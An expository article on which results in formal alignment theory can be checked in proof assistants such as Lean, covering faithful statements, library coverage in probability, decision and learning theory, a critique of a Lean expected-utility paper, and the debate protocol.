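# Which results in formal alignment theory are stated precisely enough for a computer to check

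## What a proof assistant checks, and when a theorem is ready for one

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what the people responsible for them intend. In formal alignment theory, researchers define an idealized agent, a game or a learning process, and try to prove that it must or cannot behave in some way. People tend to cite the results in the same way, though some are theorems with full proofs, some are sketches, and some are claims in English with a few symbols.

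A proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), is a program that checks every step of a proof. People write the definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. Vague definitions can't be written in such a language, so whether a result could be is a fairly strict test of how precisely it is stated.

### How the checking works

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes Lean as the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, and it is the example used here. Everything in Lean has a type. The number 3, for instance, has the type of natural numbers. A proposition is also a type, and its members are its proofs. Proving a proposition therefore means constructing a member of that type, called a "proof term", which is a finite piece of data like any program.

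The kernel, the small core of the proof assistant, makes the final check by applying fixed rules to determine whether a proof term has the right type for a given proposition. The check doesn't depend on where the term came from, so everything outside the kernel, including an AI system that searches for proofs, can be unreliable. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, compare proof terms to certificates in cryptography, where a small trusted checker verifies the output of an untrusted prover. They put Lean's reference kernel at about 8,000 lines of code.

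Their lecture notes contain a theorem short enough to read whole. Spread over four lines, it looks like this:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop)
    (h : p ∧ q) :
    q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces two propositions, p and q (`Prop` is the type of propositions). The second line gives the hypothesis, that h is a proof of "p and q". The colon at the end of that line separates what the theorem assumes from what it concludes. The third line gives the conclusion, "q and p", and the symbol `:=` closes the statement. The last line is the proof, in which `h.right` is the half of h that proves q, `h.left` is the half that proves p, and `And.intro` joins them in that order. If the halves were swapped, the term would prove "p and q", and the kernel would reject it for having the wrong type.

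A three-line statement with a one-line proof is unusual. In serious work, the proof can run to millions of lines while the statement of the main theorem still fits on a page.

### Axioms, sorry and the library

Lean has three standard axioms. The first makes logically equivalent propositions equal. The second makes equivalent objects equal once they are grouped into classes, as when the integers are built from pairs of natural numbers. The third, a form of the axiom of choice, supplies an element of any type that has one. Users can add other axioms, and Lean cannot check whether these are true. The *Axioms* chapter of the Lean Language Reference gives an example that derives 2 = 5 from a false axiom. To find such additions, users can run `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom that a theorem relies on, directly or through other theorems.

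The same command exposes unfinished work. Lean lets users write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and accepts the file with a warning. This is a reasonable way to plan a long proof, but a theorem that depends on a `sorry` has not been proved. The `sorry` may be several lemmas away, and according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor's check marks appear beside a theorem even when something it depends on contains one. The command lists the placeholder because Lean implements it as an axiom, `sorryAx`.

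Almost nobody writes formal proofs from the axioms alone. Mathlib, the main shared library for Lean 4, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions by Hales's count. A proof that needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can cite Mathlib's version. The definitions matter at least as much, because a theorem about integrals that uses Mathlib's integral relies on a definition that many specialists have already examined. If the library lacks something a theorem needs, someone must add it first, sometimes just to state the theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives the example of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry. One formal version of the statement alone needed over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

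### Formal proofs have become cheap

For decades the main obstacle to formalizing a proof was the labour involved. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026 AI systems removed most of that labour. Anthropic announced on September 4 that its model Claude had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, following a known human proof. The Lean proof is 13 million lines long and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

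On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof the next day. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) reports that Alpöge made the proof with Claude and published no version for human readers.

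Formalizations of ordinary papers are probably the better guide to how hard alignment theory would be to formalize. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes taking a beginners' course in late 2025 and having two joint papers formalized by about March 2026, with language models writing the code. More than a dozen colleagues in the same field have since done the same. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, gives a basic set of prompts for any paper under 150 pages that is self-contained except for results already in Mathlib. Most theorems in alignment theory have much shorter proofs than that. If a theorem with a clear statement and a complete proof hasn't been formalized, it is now more likely that nobody has tried than that the work is difficult.

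What the models cannot settle is what a theorem was supposed to mean.

### Faithful statements

A formal statement is faithful if it means what the informal theorem meant to its author. The kernel cannot test this, because it checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement.

Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. This kind of mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the failed attempt will eventually expose the error.

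A mistake in a formal statement is worse when the statement can still be proved, because the proof assistant reports no error. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* contain a theorem named `primes_are_odd`, which assumes that p is prime and that p = 4, and concludes that p is odd. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem is vacuously true and the kernel accepts it.

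Milder versions occur in real research. In October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. The stated main result of one of these papers is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the same paper.

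A formalization can also accidentally differ from the theorem it is meant to capture. For *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), an AI system worked for eight days on a Lean version of nearly the whole paper. On the second day it exposed gaps that several independent AI reviews had missed. But two branches of the main theorem still rested on extra hypotheses that did not follow from the paper's own. Lean accepted the proofs with these hypotheses, and someone noticed them only later, when comparing the Lean version with the manuscript.

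### Why a convincing paper proof may not be ready

An expert who reads a proof repairs it along the way, usually without noticing. The repairs are what formalization brings to the surface.

Missing hypotheses are the most common kind of gap. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a pipeline that translates papers into Lean and consults their authors about each gap. When its developers ran it on three papers of their own, five of the seven results in one paper and 15 of the 29 in another needed some revision. One proposition, about the effect of a treatment in extreme conditions, replaced one conditional average with another, which requires an independence condition that the stated assumptions do not imply. The pipeline produced an example that satisfies every stated assumption, but for which the formula gives 3/2 instead of the true value, 3/4.

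*KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) reports a similar case from a published statistics paper. The paper called a corollary "a direct consequence" of a theorem, but one of the theorem's conditions fails for part of the family that the corollary covers, exactly when a parameter β lies between 2 and log₂ 6 (about 2.58). Its authors had found the same range themselves and posted a correction seven years after publication.

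Sometimes a text states the hypothesis, but far from where it is needed. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes a textbook definition with a side condition at the end. The AI agent left the condition out, and the omission became apparent only when the proof of a later theorem kept failing. Until then, the agent could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong.

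Boundary cases look trivial but cause a lot of trouble. The slide deck *Lean*, on proof automation in mathematics, mentions a slip that Lean exposed in a paper by Terence Tao: an argument assumed n > 2 but needed n − 3 to be positive, which fails at n = 3. Lean also adds boundary cases, because its functions must return a value for every input. Mathlib, for example, sets log 0 to 0. On paper, mathematicians understand √x = exp(½ log x) to apply only to positive x. In Lean, the right side equals 1 at zero and the left side equals 0, so the formal theorem has to exclude zero explicitly.

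Theorems about probability also involve measurability, because probabilities are defined only for certain sets, called measurable sets, and averages only for measurable functions. Papers in machine learning often consider the worst error over a whole class of hypotheses. When the individual errors are measurable, the worst error over a countable class is too, but the worst error over an uncountable class may not be. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) proves its main theorem for countable classes first and then extends it, under a continuity condition, to larger classes that a countable part approximates. *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (Gupta, 2026) constructs a class for which the event in the standard proof fails the usual condition, Borel measurability, and satisfies only a weaker one.

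Some words sound mathematical but are not yet precise. "Most" has an obvious meaning for a finite list, but for an infinite set it requires a choice of measure, and a different choice can reverse the answer. "Efficient" requires a model of computation and a bound on running time as problems grow. Without growing problem sizes, the word excludes nothing, because a lookup table is fast on any fixed finite set of inputs.

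Finally, papers cite results without proving them. Whoever formalizes the paper can either prove the cited result, which may take more work than formalizing the paper itself, or assume it as an explicit hypothesis. She and Wang do the latter, mark the theorem as conditionally verified, and list every such hypothesis by name.

### One sentence, two theorems

Consider the sentence "the error on every task is at most a constant". It has two formal readings:

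```
∃ C : ℝ, ∀ t : Task, error t ≤ C
∀ t : Task, ∃ C : ℝ, error t ≤ C
```

On the first reading, a single number C bounds the error on all tasks. This rules out some error functions, such as one that equals 1 on the first task, 2 on the second, and so on. On the second reading, each task may have its own C. Every error function satisfies this, because C can be set to the error on that task. The English sentence fits both readings, and a reader who wants an interesting theorem will assume the first.

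Working papers contain many such choices. In *PaperFormalizer*'s case study, the pipeline had to make 94 interpretations explicit. Only the authors could answer a few further questions, such as whether a certain constant may depend on the sample size.

### Five grades

These distinctions give five grades for a result.

| Grade | Condition of the result | What someone would have to do next |
|---|---|---|
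| 1. Checked | A proof assistant has accepted a proof of the statement | Read the formal statement |
| 2. Ready to check | Statement and proof are complete on paper, and existing libraries can express both | Write the formal version |
| 3. Waiting on libraries | Complete on paper, but it rests on mathematics that nobody has formalized | Build the missing mathematics first |
| 4. Underspecified | Its authors present it as a theorem but leave a definition, hypothesis or quantifier to the reader | Choose a reading, then see whether the proof still works |
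| 5. Informal | A claim with no mathematical statement | Find a statement |

Each grade applies to one statement. If a Lean file proves a corollary but not the main theorem, only the corollary is checked. The grades don't measure importance, so `and_swap` is graded as checked even though it is unimportant.

The difference between grade 3 and grade 4 matters most now that proofs are easy to produce. Moving a result up from grade 2 or 3 takes computing time and some library building. For a result at grade 4, someone must first decide what it means, and its author may be the only person entitled to do that. Two different decisions can also produce two different theorems, only one of which is true.

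People also cite theorems in alignment theory as evidence about AI systems. The alignment claim is what a theorem supposedly shows about these systems, as distinct from what it states, and it needs a separate grade. For example, a proof assistant might check the full proof of a theorem about an idealized debate between two players with unlimited computing power. The claim that a debate between two language models will help a human judge reach the truth would still be informal, because the theorem doesn't define trained networks or human judges.

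## What the libraries cover in probability, decision theory and learning theory

Whether a theorem is ready to check depends on what the libraries contain, and any account of their contents goes out of date within months. Alignment theory mostly uses results from probability, decision theory and learning theory. Lean's Mathlib is strong in probability. Much of the formalized decision theory is in Isabelle, whose users publish proofs in a refereed collection called the Archive of Formal Proofs, and some of the work on reinforcement learning is in Rocq. Lean users can't import the Isabelle and Rocq proofs directly, but a checked proof in another system is good evidence that the paper proof has no hidden gap, and it gives anyone redoing it in Lean a detailed plan.

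### Probability

Mathlib builds probability on measure theory, as a graduate textbook does. A probability space is a set of possible states of the world, with a collection of measurable subsets and a measure that gives each subset in the collection a probability. A random variable is a measurable function on the states, and its expectation is an integral. Most of the differences from a textbook are in what the user has to state and prove explicitly. Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* that "random variable" already implies measurability on paper, whereas a Lean user has to add measurability as a hypothesis and prove it each time a step depends on it.

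Mathlib's definitions are also more general than a student would expect. Textbooks construct the integral in stages, first for functions with finitely many values, then for nonnegative functions, then for the rest. Mathlib has one integral for nonnegative functions and another, the Bochner integral, for functions with values in a normed space. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) formalized a whole probability textbook by proving that the textbook's definitions agree with Mathlib's and then citing Mathlib's theorems. Formalizing an alignment paper will require some of the same work, which is usually easy.

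Mathlib's main tool for conditioning is the Markov kernel, a function that takes each point of one space to a probability distribution on another. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) gives the example of weather in which a good day follows a good day with probability 0.8 and follows a bad day with probability 0.4. A randomized policy is also a kernel, since it takes an agent's observations to a distribution over actions. Mathlib's disintegration theorem splits the joint distribution of two variables into the distribution of the first and a kernel for the second, which is how the library obtains conditional distributions and Bayesian posteriors. Mathlib defines conditional independence only over standard Borel spaces. These include finite sets and the real numbers, so the restriction should rarely matter for alignment theory.

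A theorem about an agent that acts forever needs a probability distribution over infinite histories. Mathlib's Ionescu-Tulcea theorem builds one from a sequence of kernels. Degenne and colleagues formalized another way to build one, the Kolmogorov extension theorem, and used it to construct Brownian motion. For martingales (sequences whose expected next value, given the past, is the present value), Kexing Ying and Rémy Degenne added Doob's convergence theorems to Mathlib and described the work in 2023. These theorems cover discrete time, the case that matters for bets and forecasts made day by day. Work on continuous time was less advanced in December 2025, when the proof that Brownian motion is a martingale was still listed as future work.

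Concentration inequalities bound the chance that an average strays far from its mean. The standard one is Hoeffding's inequality. If X₁, …, Xₙ are independent and sub-Gaussian with constant σ², which means roughly that large values are no more likely than for a normal variable with mean 0 and variance σ², then for every t > 0

P(X₁ + … + Xₙ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2nσ²)).

If a fair coin pays +1 or −1 on each toss, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the chance of being ahead by 300 or more after 10,000 tosses is at most exp(−4.5), about 1.1 percent. Mathlib has this theorem and, since 2025, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which allows each variable to depend on earlier ones. Isabelle's collection is broader and includes Bernstein's and McDiarmid's inequalities.

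Degenne recounts a mistake he made in the conditional version of the sub-Gaussian definition. He first required only the integrability needed for the definition to make sense. When he tried to prove that the sum of two such variables is also sub-Gaussian, this assumption was too weak, so he had to strengthen the definition. Someone who proved only one theorem from the original definition could have missed the problem.

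The central limit theorem shows how fast a result can move up a grade. Jeremy Avigad and Luke Serafin's version has been in Isabelle for years. In Lean, according to the *clt* page on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, the proof in June 2025 was complete only if one assumed Prokhorov's theorem, a result about sequences of measures. Mathlib now has a complete proof in one dimension. Its documentation, under *Central limit theorem*, states that for independent, identically distributed variables with mean μ and variance v, (X₁ + … + Xₙ − nμ)/√n converges in distribution to a normal variable with mean 0 and variance v. The Isabelle version, in *Theory Central_Limit_Theorem*, also divides by the standard deviation, so it has to assume that the standard deviation is positive.

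Projects don't benefit from such additions automatically, because they fix ("pin") a version of Mathlib so that later changes can't break their proofs. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) formalizes a result about the limiting distribution of an estimator using a version without the central limit theorem, so its main theorem takes the limit as an explicit hypothesis, although it can be proved with the current library. An assumption like this in a Lean file may mean either that the library still lacks the result or that the project uses an old version.

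Coverage of information theory is less complete. Mathlib includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, but in October 2025 Degenne reported that the library had only a few of its properties and did not yet include entropy. Both existed in separate projects. Contributors to one of them had formalized entropy on finite sets, including the chain rule, for the proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture in combinatorics. For a theorem about finitely many outcomes, the missing definitions and proofs are short because entropy is then a finite sum.

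Research-level work suggests that library coverage is no longer much of an obstacle here. *Universal Radial Laws for Random Polynomials* (2026), on a problem of Paul Erdős, comes with a Lean proof of its results. The proof includes a joint central limit theorem and one with an explicit rate, which is more probability theory than most alignment theorems need.

### Decision theory and games

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is the usual reason for modelling a rational agent as a maximizer of expected utility. The agent ranks lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Its ranking must be complete and transitive. It must also satisfy independence, which means that if p is better than q, then a mixture of p with any third lottery r is better than the same mixture of q with r. The last condition is continuity, which rules out outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than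 others. The ranking meets these conditions exactly when there is a utility function on outcomes whose expected value orders the lotteries in the same way.

Julian Parsert and Cezary Kaliszyk proved both directions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem in Isabelle in 2018, for finitely many outcomes. The axioms give a utility function, and every agent with a utility function satisfies the axioms. The second direction is a valuable safeguard, as the Lean version below shows, though people usually care only about the first.

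The libraries also cover Markov decision processes well. These consist of states, actions, rewards and a kernel that gives the distribution of the next state. Value iteration finds the best policy by repeatedly replacing the value of each state with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. With a discount factor γ < 1, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge. Koundinya Vajjha and colleagues verified this argument and policy iteration in Rocq in 2021. Maximilian Schäffeler and Mohammad Abdulaziz did the same in Isabelle that year.

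In social choice theory, Tobias Nipkow proved Arrow's theorem in Isabelle in 2008. Under the theorem, if a method of combining people's rankings of three or more options respects unanimity and ranks each pair of options using only people's rankings of that pair, then it always follows one person's preferences. Wesley Holliday, Chase Norman and Eric Pacuit have formalized parts of voting theory in Lean.

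Theorems about Nash equilibria are harder to formalize for some games than for others. If the players of a finite game move in turn and see each other's moves, working backwards from the end finds an equilibrium. René Vestergaard formalized that argument in Coq in 2006. Nash's own theorem allows simultaneous moves and randomized strategies, and its usual proof uses a fixed-point theorem. Isabelle's analysis library includes Brouwer's, so it should be possible to formalize the proof there. Theorems about games between programs that read each other's source code also require formalized logic.

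Leonard Savage's theorem assumes less than von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which takes probabilities as given. It derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts, which are functions from states of the world to outcomes. A formal version could not simply use Mathlib's measures, which must be countably additive, because Savage's probabilities are only finitely additive. This is a minor problem for acts with finitely many possible outcomes, because their expected utility is a finite sum and doesn't need Mathlib's integral. At least for those acts, the theorem is stated precisely enough for a computer to check.

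Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on its choosing that act. This rule is easy to write in Lean, but a direct translation mishandles acts that the agent is certain not to take. When an event has probability zero, Mathlib's conditional measure is zero everywhere, so every expectation under it is 0. Such an act would therefore be assigned value 0, and it would rank highest if all the agent's other options had negative value. Whoever writes the formal version has to decide how to handle this case, and philosophers have proposed different answers.

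Causal decision theory replaces the conditional probability with the probability that an act would cause each outcome. Its defenders disagree about how to define that probability. Some use counterfactuals, some use a partition of the world into causal hypotheses, and some use interventions on a causal graph. Each definition could be formalized, but "causal decision theory recommends X" has no single formal statement until someone chooses one of them.

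### The 2025 Lean paper on expected utility

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) presents a Lean proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for finitely many outcomes, then defines structures for aligned AI, reward learning and safe exploration. It is the most direct attempt to connect formalized decision theory with alignment.

The problem starts with Li's continuity axiom. In the textbook version, if p is strictly better than q and q is strictly better than r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture is worse. Li's version has weaker premises, requiring only that p be at least as good as q, q at least as good as r, and p strictly better than r. It therefore also applies when q = p, where it requires some mixture of p and the worse lottery r to be strictly better than p itself.

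No expected-utility maximizer with a strict preference can satisfy this. If p has utility 1 and r has utility 0, the gamble has utility α for some α < 1, but it would need a utility above 1. The conflict also follows without utilities, because Li's independence axiom implies that p is strictly better than any such gamble. The axioms therefore hold only for an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries, which a constant utility function represents.

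The existence theorem as printed is true, so Lean has no reason to reject it, but it is not the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Li says that utility-based preferences satisfy all the axioms, but the accompanying listing proves only independence. Trying to prove continuity would have exposed the mistake, because the proof would have failed for every non-constant utility function. Parsert and Kaliszyk's second direction requires this check. Requiring strict preference in both premises is a small change that would fix the problem, and most of Li's proof would probably still work.

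The alignment part consists mainly of definitions. In Lean, a `structure` lists the data and conditions that something must have in order to count as, say, an aligned AI. Writing one down proves nothing about whether any AI system meets the conditions, or whether they are the right conditions. Write H p q for "humans find p at least as good as q" and A p q for the same judgment by the AI. Li's two central conditions then come to this:

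```
deference: (∀ r, H p r → H q r) → A p q
safety:    p risks a catastrophe → ∃ q, A q p
```

Every AI with complete preferences meets the safety condition, because q can be p itself. The condition requires only some lottery q that the AI finds at least as good as the risky lottery p. Li interprets this to mean that the AI will avoid choices that risk catastrophe. Even a strict version, in which q must be better than p, would guarantee much less than that. For an expected-utility maximizer, it would imply only that no catastrophic outcome is among the AI's favourites. It would not limit how much risk the AI will accept when every available option carries some.

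The deference condition is backwards. Under its premise, q beats everything p beats, so humans like q at least as much as p, but the condition then requires the AI to like p at least as much as q. Li's explanation in English has the premise the other way round. If the continuity axiom were repaired but this condition were not, and humans assigned utility 1 to a cure and 0 to an epidemic, an AI with the same utilities would fail the test for alignment and an AI with the utilities swapped would pass. With the axiom unrepaired, only an AI indifferent between a cure and an epidemic passes.

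For reward learning, Li wants to show that a reward model fitted to human comparisons has rational preferences. The code declares this as an `axiom` instead of proving it, and the axiom is false. Under the axiom, if the data contain at least one comparison, no comparison also appears reversed, and the model agrees with the data, then the model's preferences are complete and transitive. The axiom fails because the definition of a reward model gives its preference relation only a default value, which a user can override. For example, if the data contain only the comparison "p over q", a model whose preference relation contains only that pair satisfies every hypothesis, but its preferences are not complete.

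A false axiom is worse than a missing proof, because it can be used to prove anything. If the preference relation had been defined as a comparison of expected utilities, no axiom would have been needed, since comparisons between real numbers are always complete and transitive, and the data would have played no role.

Other pieces are placeholders. The function that should construct a utility function from preferences returns 0 for every outcome, so it can't have produced the sample results of 0.85, 0.72 and 0.65 that a comment beside it in the code gives for three stocks. The structure for safe exploration requires whoever builds a policy to supply the proof that it never takes an unsafe action. Li's text also refers to a verified bound on regret, but the listing on safe exploration doesn't define regret.

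Results that don't use the false axiom are unaffected, and `#print axioms` shows which results use it. Nothing in the printed code supports the claim that the formalization gives AI systems machine-checked safety guarantees.

### Statistical learning theory

In the titles of several works below, SLT stands for statistical learning theory, the study of when a model that does well on its training data will also do well on new data. Alignment researchers often use the same abbreviation for singular learning theory, a different subject based on algebraic geometry. A Lean library called SLT does not help with singular learning theory.

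The central difficulty in statistical learning theory is that a learner picks its hypothesis after seeing the data. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between training error and true error for a hypothesis fixed in advance. But a learner that searches through millions of hypotheses may find one that fits the sample by chance, so the theory bounds the largest gap over all hypotheses in the class.

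The project described in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, which came up above for its treatment of measurability, does this with a measure of how well a class can fit noise. Attach a random sign σₖ = ±1 to each of the n data points and see how strongly the best function in the class correlates with the signs. The Rademacher complexity Rₙ is the average of

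sup |(1/n) Σ σₖ f(xₖ)|

over signs and samples, where the supremum runs over all functions f in the class. A class that can match any pattern of signs has high complexity. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* proves that if every function in the class is bounded by b, the largest gap D between a sample average and the true average satisfies

P(D ≥ 2Rₙ + ε) ≤ exp(−ε²n / (2b²)).

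The project also proves that Rₙ ≤ 1/√n for linear functions whose weights and inputs both have length at most 1. With 10,000 data points and ε = 0.05, the gap is therefore below 0.07 for all such functions at once, except with a probability of about 4 in a million.

The linear functions form an uncountable class, so the project has to approximate it by a countable one. The two classes have the same supremum if both f(x) and the true average vary continuously with the parameters. Proving that the average is continuous takes a further argument and an additional hypothesis. The project's members could not find these conditions stated together in the standard texts.

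They needed more than two years of mostly manual work. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, built a larger library of about 30,000 lines in roughly 500 hours of supervised work, with the model Claude Opus 4.5 writing most of the proofs. It contains Dudley's entropy integral, which bounds the expected supremum of a random process by counting how many small balls it takes to cover the index set:

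E[sup Xₜ] ≤ 12√2 σ ∫₀ᴰ √(log N(ε)) dε.

Here D bounds the diameter of the set, N(ε) is the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover it, and σ controls how much the process can vary between nearby points.

Zhang and colleagues use this and a concentration theorem for Gaussian variables to prove a sharp rate for linear regression. The average squared error of the fitted function on the sample points is at most C₁σ²r/n with probability at least 1 − exp(−C₂r), where σ² is now the variance of the noise, r is the number of independent directions in the data, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. A bound for the whole class typically shrinks like 1/√n, but they reach 1/n by considering only functions close to the true one, where there is less room to fit the noise by chance.

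The work also turned up hypotheses that textbooks leave out. One of the library's main bounds requires certain suprema to be integrable and a certain set of functions to be nonempty. In Lean the integral of a non-integrable function is 0 by convention, so without the integrability assumption the bound could compare a real quantity with a meaningless zero. The library's own definitions also use 0 as a default. A set that no finite number of balls can cover gets entropy 0, as if it were a single point, and Dudley's theorem avoids this problem only because it assumes that finite covers exist.

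Three of the statements the group set out to prove were false. One used a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve that wasn't monotone. The AI agent missed the error and kept leaving `sorry` in the proof and proposing bigger rewrites until a human constructed a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues present these cases as the danger of proving the wrong thing, but errors like these and the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem above are fairly harmless compared with dangerous ones like Li's continuity axiom.

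Older work covers classical PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning theory. Alexander Bagnall and Gordon Stewart proved in Coq in 2019 that for a finite class F, a sample of order (ln|F| + ln(1/δ))/ε² is enough for training error to be within ε of true error with probability 1 − δ. The result applies in principle to real neural networks, because weights stored in 16 bits can take only finitely many values. But ln|F| is then about 11 per weight, so for ε = 0.1 the bound requires hundreds of training examples per weight, far more than large models get.

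For infinite classes, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension takes the place of ln|F|. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Mathlib has the definition and the Sauer–Shelah lemma, which bounds the number of ways a class of VC dimension d can label n points by C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d). For thresholds on a line, d = 1 and the bound is n + 1 labelings instead of 2ⁿ. Joseph Tassarotti and colleagues proved in Lean in 2021 that threshold classifiers are PAC-learnable. Although this is the first example in most courses, they had to prove that the learning algorithm is a measurable function, which textbooks assume without comment.

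### Learning by trial and error

Value iteration assumes that the agent knows how the environment works. Reinforcement learning algorithms instead estimate values from experience, so their convergence proofs must account for noise. In 2022 Vajjha and colleagues formalized a theorem of Aryeh Dvoretzky on stochastic approximation in Rocq. The theorem gives conditions under which a process that repeatedly takes small, noisy steps towards a target will reach it. Stochastic gradient descent, which is used to train nearly all neural networks, is a process of this general type.

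In 2025, Shangtong Zhang proved in Lean that two standard algorithms, Q-learning and linear temporal-difference learning, converge with probability 1. His proof covers data from a single run through the environment, where each state depends on the previous one. Other Lean users have formalized convergence rates for gradient descent and related methods.

These theorems concern tables of values, linear approximations and well-behaved objectives. Deep reinforcement learning doesn't satisfy their hypotheses, and there is no general theorem, even on paper, that it converges to an optimal policy, so there is no proof to formalize.

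### Complexity theory

Several alignment results involve efficient agents or polynomial-time judges, and the libraries help much less with these. Mathlib has Turing machines and proofs that the halting problem is undecidable and that no program can decide any nontrivial question about what programs compute. Those proofs concern whether a computation is possible. Statements about how long a computation takes are harder to formalize because of what a function is in Lean.

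Bubble sort and merge sort return the same output on every list of numbers, so one can prove in Lean that they are equal as functions. Equal functions share all their properties, so "runs in n log n steps" can't be a property of a Lean function, or bubble sort would have it too. To prove a bound on running time, one has to define a type of programs, specify what counts as a step, and show that a particular program computes the function within the bound.

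Mathlib defines polynomial-time computability using a Turing machine with several stacks, and the example that comes with the definition is the identity function. To prove that a more complex function is computable in polynomial time, someone has to construct a machine and count its steps, including the copying and rewinding that papers omit when they call a function "clearly in polynomial time". The Cook–Levin theorem, the founding result on NP-completeness, dates from 1971 but had no Coq proof until Lennard Gäher and Fabian Kunze published one in 2021. They avoided most of the machine construction by using a small functional programming language whose running times match those of Turing machines up to a polynomial. In 2023, Frank Balbach proved the theorem in Isabelle using Turing machines directly.

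An easier method is to count only one resource-intensive operation, such as oracle queries, and ignore the rest. The proof then needs no machine model. The theorem is also weaker, because it allows an algorithm that makes few queries but takes centuries to process the answers.

### Present, partial and missing

The table gathers these results by subject. "Lean" without further detail means a project outside Mathlib.

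| Subject | Present | Partial | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Measure theory, conditional expectation, kernels, discrete-time martingales, Hoeffding's inequality, one-dimensional central limit theorem (Mathlib) | Information theory: divergence in Mathlib, entropy in separate projects as of October 2025 | Little that alignment theorems need |
| Decision theory | Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem (Isabelle); value and policy iteration (Isabelle, Rocq); Arrow's theorem (Isabelle) | Von Neumann–Morgenstern in Lean, until someone corrects the continuity axiom; Nash equilibria for games played in turns (Rocq) | An agreed definition of causal decision theory |
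| Learning theory | Rademacher bound, Dudley's integral, sharp regression rate (Lean); VC dimension and Sauer–Shelah lemma (Mathlib) | PAC bounds for particular classes (Lean, Rocq) | Useful bounds for large neural networks, which these theorems don't supply on paper either |
| Reinforcement learning | Q-learning and linear temporal-difference learning (Lean); stochastic approximation (Rocq) | Gradient methods under standard assumptions (Lean) | A general convergence theorem for deep reinforcement learning, on paper or in code |
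| Complexity theory | Halting problem (Mathlib); Cook–Levin theorem (Rocq, Isabelle) | Polynomial time: defined in Mathlib, with little built on it | A way to read running time off an ordinary Lean function |

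## Debate: a protocol whose correctness has been checked in Lean

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to check directly. Two systems argue for opposite answers to a question, each trying to expose the other's mistakes, and a human judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei introduced it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that judging such an argument would be much easier than answering the question, and that the debater with the right answer would have the advantage. Versions of this hope can be stated as theorems in complexity theory, and one of them has a proof in Lean.

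### Two debaters and a weak judge

In the theory, the judge is an algorithm that must finish in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, can compute anything. Which questions the judge can settle depends on how many messages the debaters send.

With no messages, the judge can answer only questions in the class P, which a polynomial-time algorithm can answer alone. With one message from Alice, the class grows to NP, where every "yes" has a short proof that the judge can check. If the number of messages can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class grows to PSPACE, which contains every question an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Theorem 1 of *AI safety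 via debate* states that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play gives the right answer.

The proof is a recursion. Suppose Alice claims that a certain computation ends in "yes" after 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Nobody can read that many steps, so Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway. If the original claim is false, either the start doesn't lead to Alice's midpoint or the midpoint doesn't lead to "yes". Bob picks one half of the computation, and they repeat the procedure on it. After 100 rounds one step is left, and the judge checks it. An honest Alice always gives true midpoints, so Bob has no false half to pick, but if she is lying, he can pick one every time.

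In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras write this recursion out as a protocol, but with a small error. Bob sends 1 to object to the first half and 0 to object to the second, but the next line continues the debate in the half he did not object to. A formal proof would fail until someone corrected the line. The theorem is complete on paper but has not been formalized, because Mathlib has so little on polynomial time and space.

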